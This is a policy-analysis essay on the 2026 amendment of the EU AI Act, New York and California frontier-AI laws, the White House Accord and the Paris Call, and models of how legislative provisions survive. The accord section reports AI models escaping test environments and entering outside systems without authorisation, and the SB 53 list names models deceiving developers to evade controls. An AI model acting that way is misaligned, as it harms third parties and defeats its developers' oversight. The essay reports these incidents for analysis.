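According to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the Commission wanted the power to start the rules once it decided that adequate standards, common specifications or official guidance existed. Stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after that decision, and systems built into products 12 months after it. Without a decision, the rules would have started on a later fixed date.

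This would have spared companies from complying before they had any official tools. But it would also have created a new veto point, because anyone who could delay the standards could have delayed the law, at least until the fixed date. An official opinion summarised in Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* warned that "moveable" timelines could undermine legal certainty and affect fundamental rights. It also suggested that legislators consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

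The legislators rejected the movable start date and wrote fixed dates into the law. They left most of the transparency rules on schedule. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing these rules on 2 August.

### The deal and the votes

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted a joint report five days later (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The negotiators failed to reach a deal in April (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) but reached one on 7 May, after nine hours of talks in the third trilogue.

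Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reports that without a deal the high-risk rules would have started on 2 August. Anyone who preferred the original date therefore only had to prevent an agreement, whereas supporters of the original Act had needed one. The main dispute, however, was over how much more to cut. The Parliament wanted to exempt all products that already had their own safety legislation, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Its lead negotiator, the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari, said it had tried to move 12 laws out of the AI Act's direct reach and the Council had accepted only the one on machinery. Exempting machinery was a key German demand.

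The ambassadors confirmed the text on 13 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. About 65% of the members who took part voted in favour, compared with 85% for the original Act in March 2024. The Council approved the text on 29 June.

Secondary sources differ on the date of adoption. Marcelin, for example, gives 29 May, before either institution had voted. The Official Journal's text of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) lists the votes of 16 and 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, which EUR-Lex labels as the date of signature. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July under an urgency clause. If publication had slipped by ten days, the postponed rules would have started to apply.

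### Old and new dates

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in recruitment, education or border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
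| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Postponing the rules for high-risk systems can also exempt more systems from them. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's preamble, one unit sold before the start date is enough to exempt every later unit of the same type and model.

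Suppose in November 2027 a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants. It can keep selling that version after 2 December without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original dates, only products launched before August 2026 would have been exempt. Software companies revise their products often, so many will probably lose the exemption eventually, but they have an incentive to argue that a revision is not "significant". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

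### Duties on general-purpose models

The amendment changes no duty in Articles 51 to 55, which define general-purpose models with systemic risk and set out what their providers must do. The only change to that chapter concerns the Commission's power to approve codes of practice. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this by reproducing the whole Act with additions in green and deletions in red.

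Two other changes affect the companies that build these models. Article 25 now lists AI models among the components whose suppliers must make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The amendment also introduces fines for breaching this duty.

The AI Office will also be the only supervisor of most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The exceptions include systems used in regulated products and critical infrastructure. When inspecting a company over the systems it supervises, the Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. It can also make a company's promises legally binding and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The largest developers' duties for their models are unchanged, but their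 products will have a better-equipped supervisor.

The legislators did not explain in the regulation why they left the model duties unchanged. These duties had applied for almost a year, so there was no start date to postpone, and weakening them would have required an open argument about their content. This is only a partial explanation, because the legislators weakened another rule that already applied.

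### Rules that legislators weakened or added

Since February 2025, Article 4 had required every provider and user of AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support" it, and the article states that they do not have to guarantee any particular level. The preamble gives the burden on smaller companies as a reason. Supervisors, who could previously ask whether employees understood the system they were using, will now mainly ask whether the employer did something to help them learn.

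The definition of a safety component also became narrower. An AI system built into a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. This seems reasonable for a washing machine that chooses its own programme, but manufacturers decide a system's intended purpose and so influence whether it is covered.

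For machinery, the legislators replaced the AI Act's direct requirements with equivalent ones that the Commission must still add to the annex of the machinery regulation by delegated act. These must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, machines with AI safety functions will have to meet only the general machinery rules. Because the law sets a date, a government could sue the Commission for missing it, as Sweden did over the criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals, but the court took 17 months to rule in that case.

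Not every change favoured companies. After a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, the negotiators banned "nudifier" tools, which create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A second ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

A provider breaks the bans if it markets a system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it. A general image generator can therefore stay on the market if it reliably blocks these requests, even if an expert could alter it to fulfill them. Users are liable only if they use a system to make such material.

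According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, medical uses, or depictions to which the person has explicitly consented. Much of the ban's effect will depend on how regulators judge safeguards for openly released models, because developers cannot filter requests to a model once someone has downloaded it.

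### The announced deal and the published text

The 2026 amendment allows a much better comparison than the original Act, whose compromise text the Council released in 2024, eight weeks after the deal. The amendment's text is in the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026), dated 13 May, six days after the deal.

| Provision | Council's announcement | Text of 13 May | Published law |
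|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Same | Same |
| New bans | From 2 December 2026 | Same | Same |
| Commission acts that limit AI Act duties where they overlap with product law | Implementing acts | Delegated acts | Delegated acts, with an explicit right of veto |
| Extra time to mark AI-generated content | Three months, until 2 December | Four months, until 2 December | Same as in May |

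The Parliament can veto delegated acts but not implementing acts. As announced, the deal would therefore have let the Commission set aside parts of the AI Act for some products without the Parliament being able to stop it. Either lawyers corrected the type of act in the six days after the deal, or the press office described it wrongly. The second explanation looks more likely, because the Council repeated "implementing acts" when it announced its final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows. By then the text had referred to delegated acts for almost seven weeks.

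The "three months" figure was also wrong, since 2 August to 2 December is four months. Someone who read only the press release and the law could conclude that companies had gained a month after the deal, although the deadline never moved.

Between 13 May and publication, the lawyers repaired the text without weakening it. The May version gave the Commission new powers to adopt delegated acts but left them off the lists in the AI Act and the machinery regulation that set how long such powers last and how the legislators can object. The published law adds them to those lists, so the Parliament and the Council have three months to block an act that limits AI Act duties and two months to block one on machinery, and can extend both periods. The lawyers also corrected cross-references, renumbered articles and added the machinery regulation to the title.

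This was a fairly easy test because most of the provisions reduced the burden on companies, so the best-funded lobbies had little reason to attack the text after the deal. All sides also faced the 2 August deadline. The nudifier ban did restrict companies and survived intact, but few of them would have wanted to defend such tools in public.

### Whether the delay was necessary

The legislators justified the postponement by citing missing standards and guidance, and the late appointment of national authorities. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quotes Hanane Taidi, whose organisation, TIC Council, represents the companies that assess products' compliance. She said many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating authorities. Without those authorities, she said, nobody could officially approve the assessors, and "the system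 cannot fully function".

This argument is strong for products that need an outside assessment, because a manufacturer cannot obtain one if no assessor has approval. Among stand-alone systems, however, it applies only to biometric ones. Other providers of stand-alone systems, such as companies selling recruitment software, assess their own. Without standards, this would have been harder and more expensive, but still possible. Stand-alone systems nevertheless received the longer postponement, 16 months against 12 for products.

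*The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gave a milder defence when the Commission made its proposal. It called the changes to the AI Act "calibration, not capitulation" and argued that strict enforcement was never going to begin overnight, since standards were unfinished and authorities still had to hire staff. If so, the legislators only made official a delay in enforcement that would have happened anyway. But a law that applies has some effect even without active supervisors, because companies' lawyers advise them to follow it and business customers can ask them for proof of compliance.

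The case against the delay is that it rewarded those who had not prepared. Governments were late in appointing authorities, then approved a law postponing the rules, citing their own lateness as a reason. The Commission could have adopted common specifications to make up for the late standards, but the specifications were late too. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had already spent money that their competitors could keep for another year or more.

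Keeping the original date to punish governments and standards bodies, however, would have put much of the burden on companies, including those that had prepared as well as they could without standards. Postponing the date only for systems that need outside assessors would have answered part of the objection.

The amendment does little to prevent another postponement. Under a recital in its preamble, the Commission should make sure the supporting measures are ready "in due time", but recitals are not binding. One piece of guidance, on how companies should monitor their systems after sale, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the stand-alone rules start. If that guidance or the standards are late, companies can repeat their 2025 case for a postponement and cite this amendment as a precedent.

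### Whether the changes were cosmetic

Critics attacked the amendment from opposite sides. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported the view that Europe was caving in to Big Tech. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, Brussels only gave itself more time.

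The text supports Raposo on stand-alone systems. Once the rules apply, a provider of recruitment software will have to meet nearly the same requirements as in the 2024 law. Smaller companies get simpler paperwork, and medium-sized ones get lower maximum fines. Providers must still register the systems they consider exempt, but they have to submit less information than before.

The Big Tech criticism doesn't apply well to the general-purpose model rules, because the duties that fall most heavily on the largest developers did not change. Machine makers benefited most clearly. Before the amendment, the AI Act's requirements would have applied to their products automatically from August 2027. Now no AI-specific requirements will apply to those products until the Commission adopts its delegated act and the veto period passes.

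## Frontier AI commitments in US state laws and voluntary accords

The EU's institutions amended the AI Act through a series of public votes. New York's governor obtained a deeper rewrite of a frontier AI law in private talks, because the legislature needed her signature. An American state bill passes through fewer stages than an EU law, but the governor alone controls the last one. The voluntary accords that AI companies signed in Washington and Paris in autumn 2026 have no such stages, and each company can weaken its own promise.

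### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 but did not have to send it to Governor Kathy Hochul immediately. Legislative leaders often hold a contested bill for months while the governor's staff negotiate over it, because the governor can veto it and an override needs two thirds of both chambers.

The negotiations can end in a "chapter amendment", in which the governor signs the bill as passed and legislative leaders promise to amend it with a second bill early in the next session. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on these terms in December 2025, and the legislature passed the agreed changes in 2026.

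If the legislators had broken their promise, the June text would have remained law. They have good reason to keep such promises, because the governor can veto their bills the following year. Hochul's deal was also safer than Germany's with the Commission over car emissions, because she made it with the people who would vote on the amendment.

| | Text passed in June 2025 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
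| Developers with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
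| Supervision | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

The ban on release was the most important provision lost. "Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under the June text, the attorney general could have argued in court that a company should not have released a model, even if the company had fully followed its own safety plan. Under the amended law, a company has to publish a plan, follow it and report truthfully. The state can punish a company for breaking its plan but not for writing a weak one.

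The change in scope matters less today because the largest developers earn far more than $500 million a year. It could matter for a well-funded laboratory that trains very large models but sells almost nothing. Such a company would have faced every duty under the June text but may avoid most of them under the revenue test.

The legislature published both New York texts, so anyone can compare them. People outside the negotiations could not make a similar comparison for the AI Act's December 2023 deal. But the New York texts do not show who asked for each change, because Hochul's office and the legislators negotiated in private.

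### What California kept after a veto

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most expensive AI models. While the bill was in the legislature, Wiener had dropped a proposed regulatory agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. These concessions did not win Newsom's signature, just as concessions did not win Germany's vote for the due diligence directive. The California legislature can override a veto but has not done so for more than four decades.

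Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish it | Same, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
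| Shutdown | Ability to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

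The duties to publish, report and protect whistleblowers survived in some form, but not the duties that would have let the state or an auditor judge the model itself. An intermediate draft of SB 53 still required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 explains little of how that bill differs from SB 53. He objected that SB 1047 selected models by size and cost, regardless of use, and that this could make the public falsely confident about smaller models. Yet SB 53 also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and adds a test based on the company's revenue. SB 53 changed how much a company could be forced to do and how much it could be made to pay. Developers had attacked SB 1047 on those points, so their opposition is a better guide to the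 outcome than the veto message.

SB 53 also lets companies decide how to manage catastrophic risk, which the EU settles through a code of practice. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow it. The developer may change the framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

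### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws, and opponents of state AI rules have tried to get it to do so. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed at the end of the year.

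The choice of bills was deliberate. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, while a budget bill needs only a simple majority, and Congress passes a defence bill every year. A provision attached to either can become law without a separate vote unless someone forces one, as senators did in July.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. It called for a draft federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety but not for frontier AI safety. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations to Congress for a similar law.

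Neither the order nor the recommendations set aside any state law, which only Congress or a court can do. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. The threat may still have affected the law's content. Critics complain of a "patchwork" of state rules, and New York's amended text is much closer to California's than the June version was.

A federal override would be the most efficient way to remove these duties, because a single provision could end both states' laws without changing their wording or requiring a recorded vote in Albany or Sacramento. How much the public would lose depends on whether Congress replaces them with a federal duty.

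### The White House Accord

The administration's own response to frontier AI risk was a voluntary accord that creates no regulatory requirements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the document is two pages long, including the signatures, and that Trump published it on Truth Social.

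The accord describes four layers of controls:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
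- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin compares the accord with the agreements he used to negotiate as deputy director of the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. Martin writes that a government lawyer would strike both words immediately because nobody could prove that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. He finds "will" only in a promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

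The text is a little firmer than that. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a closing statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. But this promise has no date or penalty, and it refers back to layers that the document only outlines. According to the same passage, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

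The promise to hold meetings may benefit the companies more than the public. Competitors who agree on how fast or how carefully to develop a product risk breaking antitrust law, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government to waive those rules for work on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would tolerate such agreements. The companies would then write their own standards, whereas independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice.

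One part of the accord goes further than California's law. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. The accord says companies should prevent this. SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which must involve one of the following:

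- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- death or injury after the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A break-in that hurt nobody and involved no deception would probably fall outside all four.

### The deadlines for December and January

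The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the signatories met the White House's AI task force, which had been at work since October and is chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The task force must report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which end in late January or February 2027 depending on when the count began. The Deccan Chronicle headline *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) describes a rather different purpose.

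*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's statement of what the companies agreed to. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the same dates.

| Accord, September 2026 | Commitment in December | Date | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap for them | 31 December 2026 | How long the roadmap may take |
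| Internal controls | Have "minimum internal standards" in place | 31 January 2027 | What the standards must contain |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 | Its size and powers |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 | When the audit must end |
| Board committee | "Aim" to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether the meeting takes place |

These dates are an improvement, because an outsider can check in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But several of the dated commitments cover only a first step toward the original goal. Under the accord, an auditor should assess whether the controls work, but a company can meet the December commitment by signing a contract with one. Similarly, the board committee was supposed to oversee the whole system, but the December commitment is only an intention to meet.

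The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Auditors must be in place a month before the minimum standards exist, so they cannot begin by checking a company against them, though they could perhaps use that month to learn how the company works. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due. Companies may finish the standards early, but a committee that met on 31 January could review little beyond whether the standards had been written.

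The word "internal" in the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards" also leaves unclear whether the six companies share one minimum or each set their own. A shared minimum would let a government or a journalist compare the companies, but if each company sets its own, the minimum is whatever the least ambitious company decides. The companies' promise to meet and establish standards suggests a shared text, but the promise has no date.

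*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, is more favourable. It calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, although it says the accord leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The accord's speed supports this view. The companies' first deadlines fall three months after they signed, whereas California took more than a year to replace the bill that Newsom vetoed, and New York's law will take effect some 18 months after the legislature passed it. The accord also revived outside audits, which California had twice removed.

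### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The Élysée gives its account in *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reproduces a social media post in which Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities, including better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models' risks.

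In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

Each qualifier gives a company a separate reason to refuse outside testing. The company can say that such testing is not appropriate for a particular model, or that the risk is too small to justify it. The reference to existing practices gives companies the most latitude, because one that has never let outsiders test its models before release could say that its practice is to test them itself. The declaration names nobody to judge these refusals, so the decision is left to the developer.

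In an earlier passage of the same declaration, all the signatories commit, without these qualifiers, to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. But where a country has no such standards, only the developer's own paragraph applies.

Other commitments vary in the same way:

- Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This is one of the clearest promises in the text, and it covers the unreleased models whose status under the AI Act is disputed. It does not reach copies of an open model that other people have downloaded.
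- On removing a model's safeguards, which anyone with the technical skill can do to an open model, developers only "acknowledge the risk".
- On incidents, the signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.
- They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository.

None of these has a deadline, so a signatory that has published no findings by 2028 can say that it still intends to. Stanciuc adds that the text sets no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French safety organisation CeSIA criticised it as lacking teeth.

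The list of signatories is also incomplete. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies on 10 November. The Dutch ministry's list of the same day has nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Some governments may have joined after the first count, but that would not explain the missing company. A reader could settle such a question about a law by checking the official journal.

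OpenAI and Anthropic signed both accords. Google and Meta signed only the Washington accord, in which they agreed to outside auditors. The only government involved in that accord had no plan to enforce the commitment, whereas several governments involved in the Paris accord already regulate the two companies or might.

### Who can weaken a promise

| Instrument | Who can weaken it | What outsiders would see | Cost of weakening it |
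|---|---|---|---|
| State law | The legislature and governor, Congress, or a court | A published bill, vote or judgment | Winning a majority or a lawsuit |
| A company's own framework under SB 53 | The company | The new version and the reasons, within 30 days | Little, if it publishes the change |
| White House Accord | Each company | Possibly nothing | Bad publicity, and the administration's displeasure |
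| Paris Call | Each signatory | Possibly nothing | Bad publicity |

A company can abandon part of the White House Accord by doing less than it said it would, whereas escaping a state law takes allies in a legislature, where opponents get a chance to object. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the first people to learn that a control has failed all work for the company or are paid by it. The White House might find out at a meeting with the task force, but it has no duty to tell anyone. The official record of the deadlines is a post on the social network X.

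Penalties for breaking a promise are also low under the state laws. Martin cites revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8 billion for Anthropic in 2025. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would have been about 0.02% of that revenue. The AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide turnover, would have been about $138 million. SB 1047's maximum for a first offence would have been at least $10 million, since the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train.

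Martin's argument about incentives therefore also applies to state law. He thinks companies will move money and computing power from capabilities to safety only when a safety failure costs them more than falling behind, and neither the accord nor a $1 million fine changes that balance. State law mostly adds information, because companies must report serious incidents and may not make materially false statements about their safety work. A prosecutor, an insurer or a customer suing for damages could use those reports and statements, and the resulting losses might be far larger than the fine.

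The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might pursue a firm that advertised its compliance with the voluntary accord while ignoring it. The accord's vague wording makes this difficult, since a lawyer would have to show that a company did not "believe" it "should" have an auditor. The December commitments are easier to enforce because it is clear whether a company hired an auditor by a given day.

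SB 53 offers a more direct route. If a signatory wrote the accord's four layers into its published framework, it would have to follow them. California's attorney general could then seek a penalty if the company dismissed its auditor and carried on. The company could still remove the layers later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons. This would work as long as Congress leaves California's law in place.

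## Estimating whether a provision will survive

A provision can be likely to survive each stage after a political agreement and still be unlikely to survive them all. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this argument in *Implementation* (1973), a study of an American job-creation project. Multiplying the chances of surviving each stage, as they did, is a simple way to estimate a provision's overall chance, but few of the figures needed exist.

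### Multiplying the stages

*The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole 2011) recounts how the US Economic Development Administration funded an aircraft hangar and a terminal in Oakland, California. The plan was for a private company to lease the terminal, expand and hire minority workers. The money was available and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky found causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to give approval, and agreements had to hold after people reached them.

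If a provision must pass *n* independent stages and has the same chance *p* at each, its chance of passing all of them is *p*^*n*. For the seven stages from technical drafting to amendment, that chance is 0.93 when *p* is 0.99, 0.70 when *p* is 0.95, and 0.48 when *p* is 0.90. A project that needs 70 approvals, each 99% likely, has slightly less than an even chance of getting them all.

In practice the seven stages have different probabilities, and the smallest affects the product most. Six stages at 0.99 and one at 0.5 give 0.47, almost the same as seven stages at 0.90. Making the six strong stages certain would raise the result only to 0.50, whereas improving the weak one to 0.75 would raise it to 0.71. Someone defending a provision should therefore look for its weakest stage. For the ban on hormone-disrupting pesticides, that was the Commission's criteria. For the due diligence directive,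 it was first the Council's vote and then the amendment.

### When one stage affects another

When the stages are dependent, multiplying their probabilities gives a provision's chance of survival only if each figure is the chance of passing that stage given that the provision passed the earlier ones. Few people estimate it that way. They judge each stage separately, and those estimates only narrow the chance of survival to a range.

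A provision's chance of surviving all seven stages is at most its chance of passing the hardest one. It reaches that upper limit when every provision that would fail any other stage would also fail the hardest. The chance is lowest when no provision would fail more than one stage, because the risks of failure then add up. Seven stages with a 10% risk each would give a 70% risk of failure, or a 30% chance of survival.

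| Chance at each of the seven stages | Failures never coincide | Independent stages | Failures coincide as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Six at 0.99 and one at 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

When several stages are moderately risky, the formula barely narrows the estimate, since survival probabilities of 0.30 and 0.90 are both possible. When one stage is clearly weak, dependence between stages has little effect on the estimate.

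Dependence between stages sometimes helps a provision survive. The groups that united against France's changes to the Digital Services Act would probably have united again at the next stage. But dependence can also hurt a provision, because people concede at one stage when they expect to continue the fight at another. Governments that doubted the AI Act could accept it in February 2024 partly because they hoped to influence the codes of practice later.

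*Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) treats a policy's chance of adoption as something lawmakers influence, because it depends on who gains, who loses and by how much. It examines ten American environmental laws for devices that spread the costs and benefits, such as coupling a policy with other legislation or phasing it in. Phasing in the AI Act made it more likely to pass, but it also made the high-risk rules less likely to survive afterwards, because opponents had two years to reopen them.

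Elinor Bowen relaxed the independence assumption in a 1982 reply to Pressman and Wildavsky. Alexander (1989) went further in *Improbable Implementation*, finding that Pressman and Wildavsky's proof depended on its assumptions and computations, that their probabilities had no empirical basis, and that their model fitted only one special case of implementation. Hupe (2011) observed in *The Thesis of Incongruent Implementation* that policymakers still commonly believed that more links mean less success, although researchers had hardly investigated the idea since Bowen's critique.

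EU governments reopened about 2% of the trilogue deals from the 2019–2024 term, so a deal has roughly a 98% chance of surviving the confirming votes. A single contested provision will usually have a lower chance.

### Trying again

Supporters who lose a vote can often hold another one. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a stage with a 0.5 chance, two attempts raise the chance to 0.75 and three raise it to 0.88. In the chain with one weak stage, overall survival rises from 0.47 to 0.71 with two attempts and 0.82 with three.

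The platform work directive is a fairly good example of a provision surviving an initial refusal intact, because governments confirmed in March 2024 a text they had refused in February. The due diligence directive passed on a later attempt in a weaker form, after Belgium won a majority by cutting the number of companies covered.

Opponents can try again too. If each of their attempts has a chance *q* of succeeding, the provision's chance of surviving *m* attempts is (1 − *q*)^*m*. With four attempts at 20% each, it has a 41% chance of surviving. In the United States, opponents of state AI laws tried to override them through a budget bill and then through a defence bill, and failed both times.

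Supporters of a provision need to win once before a deadline, such as an election. After that, opponents have no deadline, and a provision that has survived three attacks can still fall to a fourth.

### Losing part of a provision

So far a provision has either passed a stage or failed it, but most of the damage in the EU cases was partial. Suppose that at each stage a provision has a 90% chance of passing intact, an 8% chance of losing half its strength and a 2% chance of disappearing. After seven stages:

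- it is fully intact with a probability of 0.48
- it exists in some form with a probability of 0.87
- it keeps, on average, 65% of its original strength.

All three results describe the same provision, so a claim that a duty has "a good chance of surviving" means little unless the speaker specifies which result they mean. In March 2024, for example, ambassadors approved a version of the due diligence directive that kept its main duties but covered only about a third of the companies in the original deal. That version counts as a success if the only test is adoption, but not if the provision must keep its original text.

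Counting companies works for thresholds but not for every provision. For example, there is no natural unit for measuring how much deleting the word "serious" weakened the police rule on recorded footage.

### What happens to laws after adoption

Trilogues might produce fragile laws, since a few people settle the text behind closed doors. The closest tests of this idea concern the period before adoption. Laloux's *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations* compared the Commission's proposals with the adopted laws for 1,192 files from 1999 to 2016. An algorithm counted the word edits needed to turn one text into the other and scaled the result from 0 to 1. Half of the files were first-reading deals from trilogues. Another 19% were "trivial", meaning the Parliament and the Council had nothing to negotiate.

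When Laloux grouped the trivial files with the formally negotiated ones, trilogue deals appeared to change proposals more, by 0.12 on the scale. When he separated the two groups, trilogue deals changed proposals slightly less, by 0.04. The first result came mostly from files that nobody had disputed. Pierce (2023), in *Trilogues in EU Legislation*, also found that files with trilogues changed neither more nor less than others, while complex texts changed more.

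Neither study follows a law after adoption, so they cannot show whether legislators amend trilogue laws sooner than other laws. Recent laws would be a poor test anyway, because few were adopted after first reading and could serve as a comparison. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) shows that the share of files adopted at first reading had already reached 89% in the 2014–2019 term.

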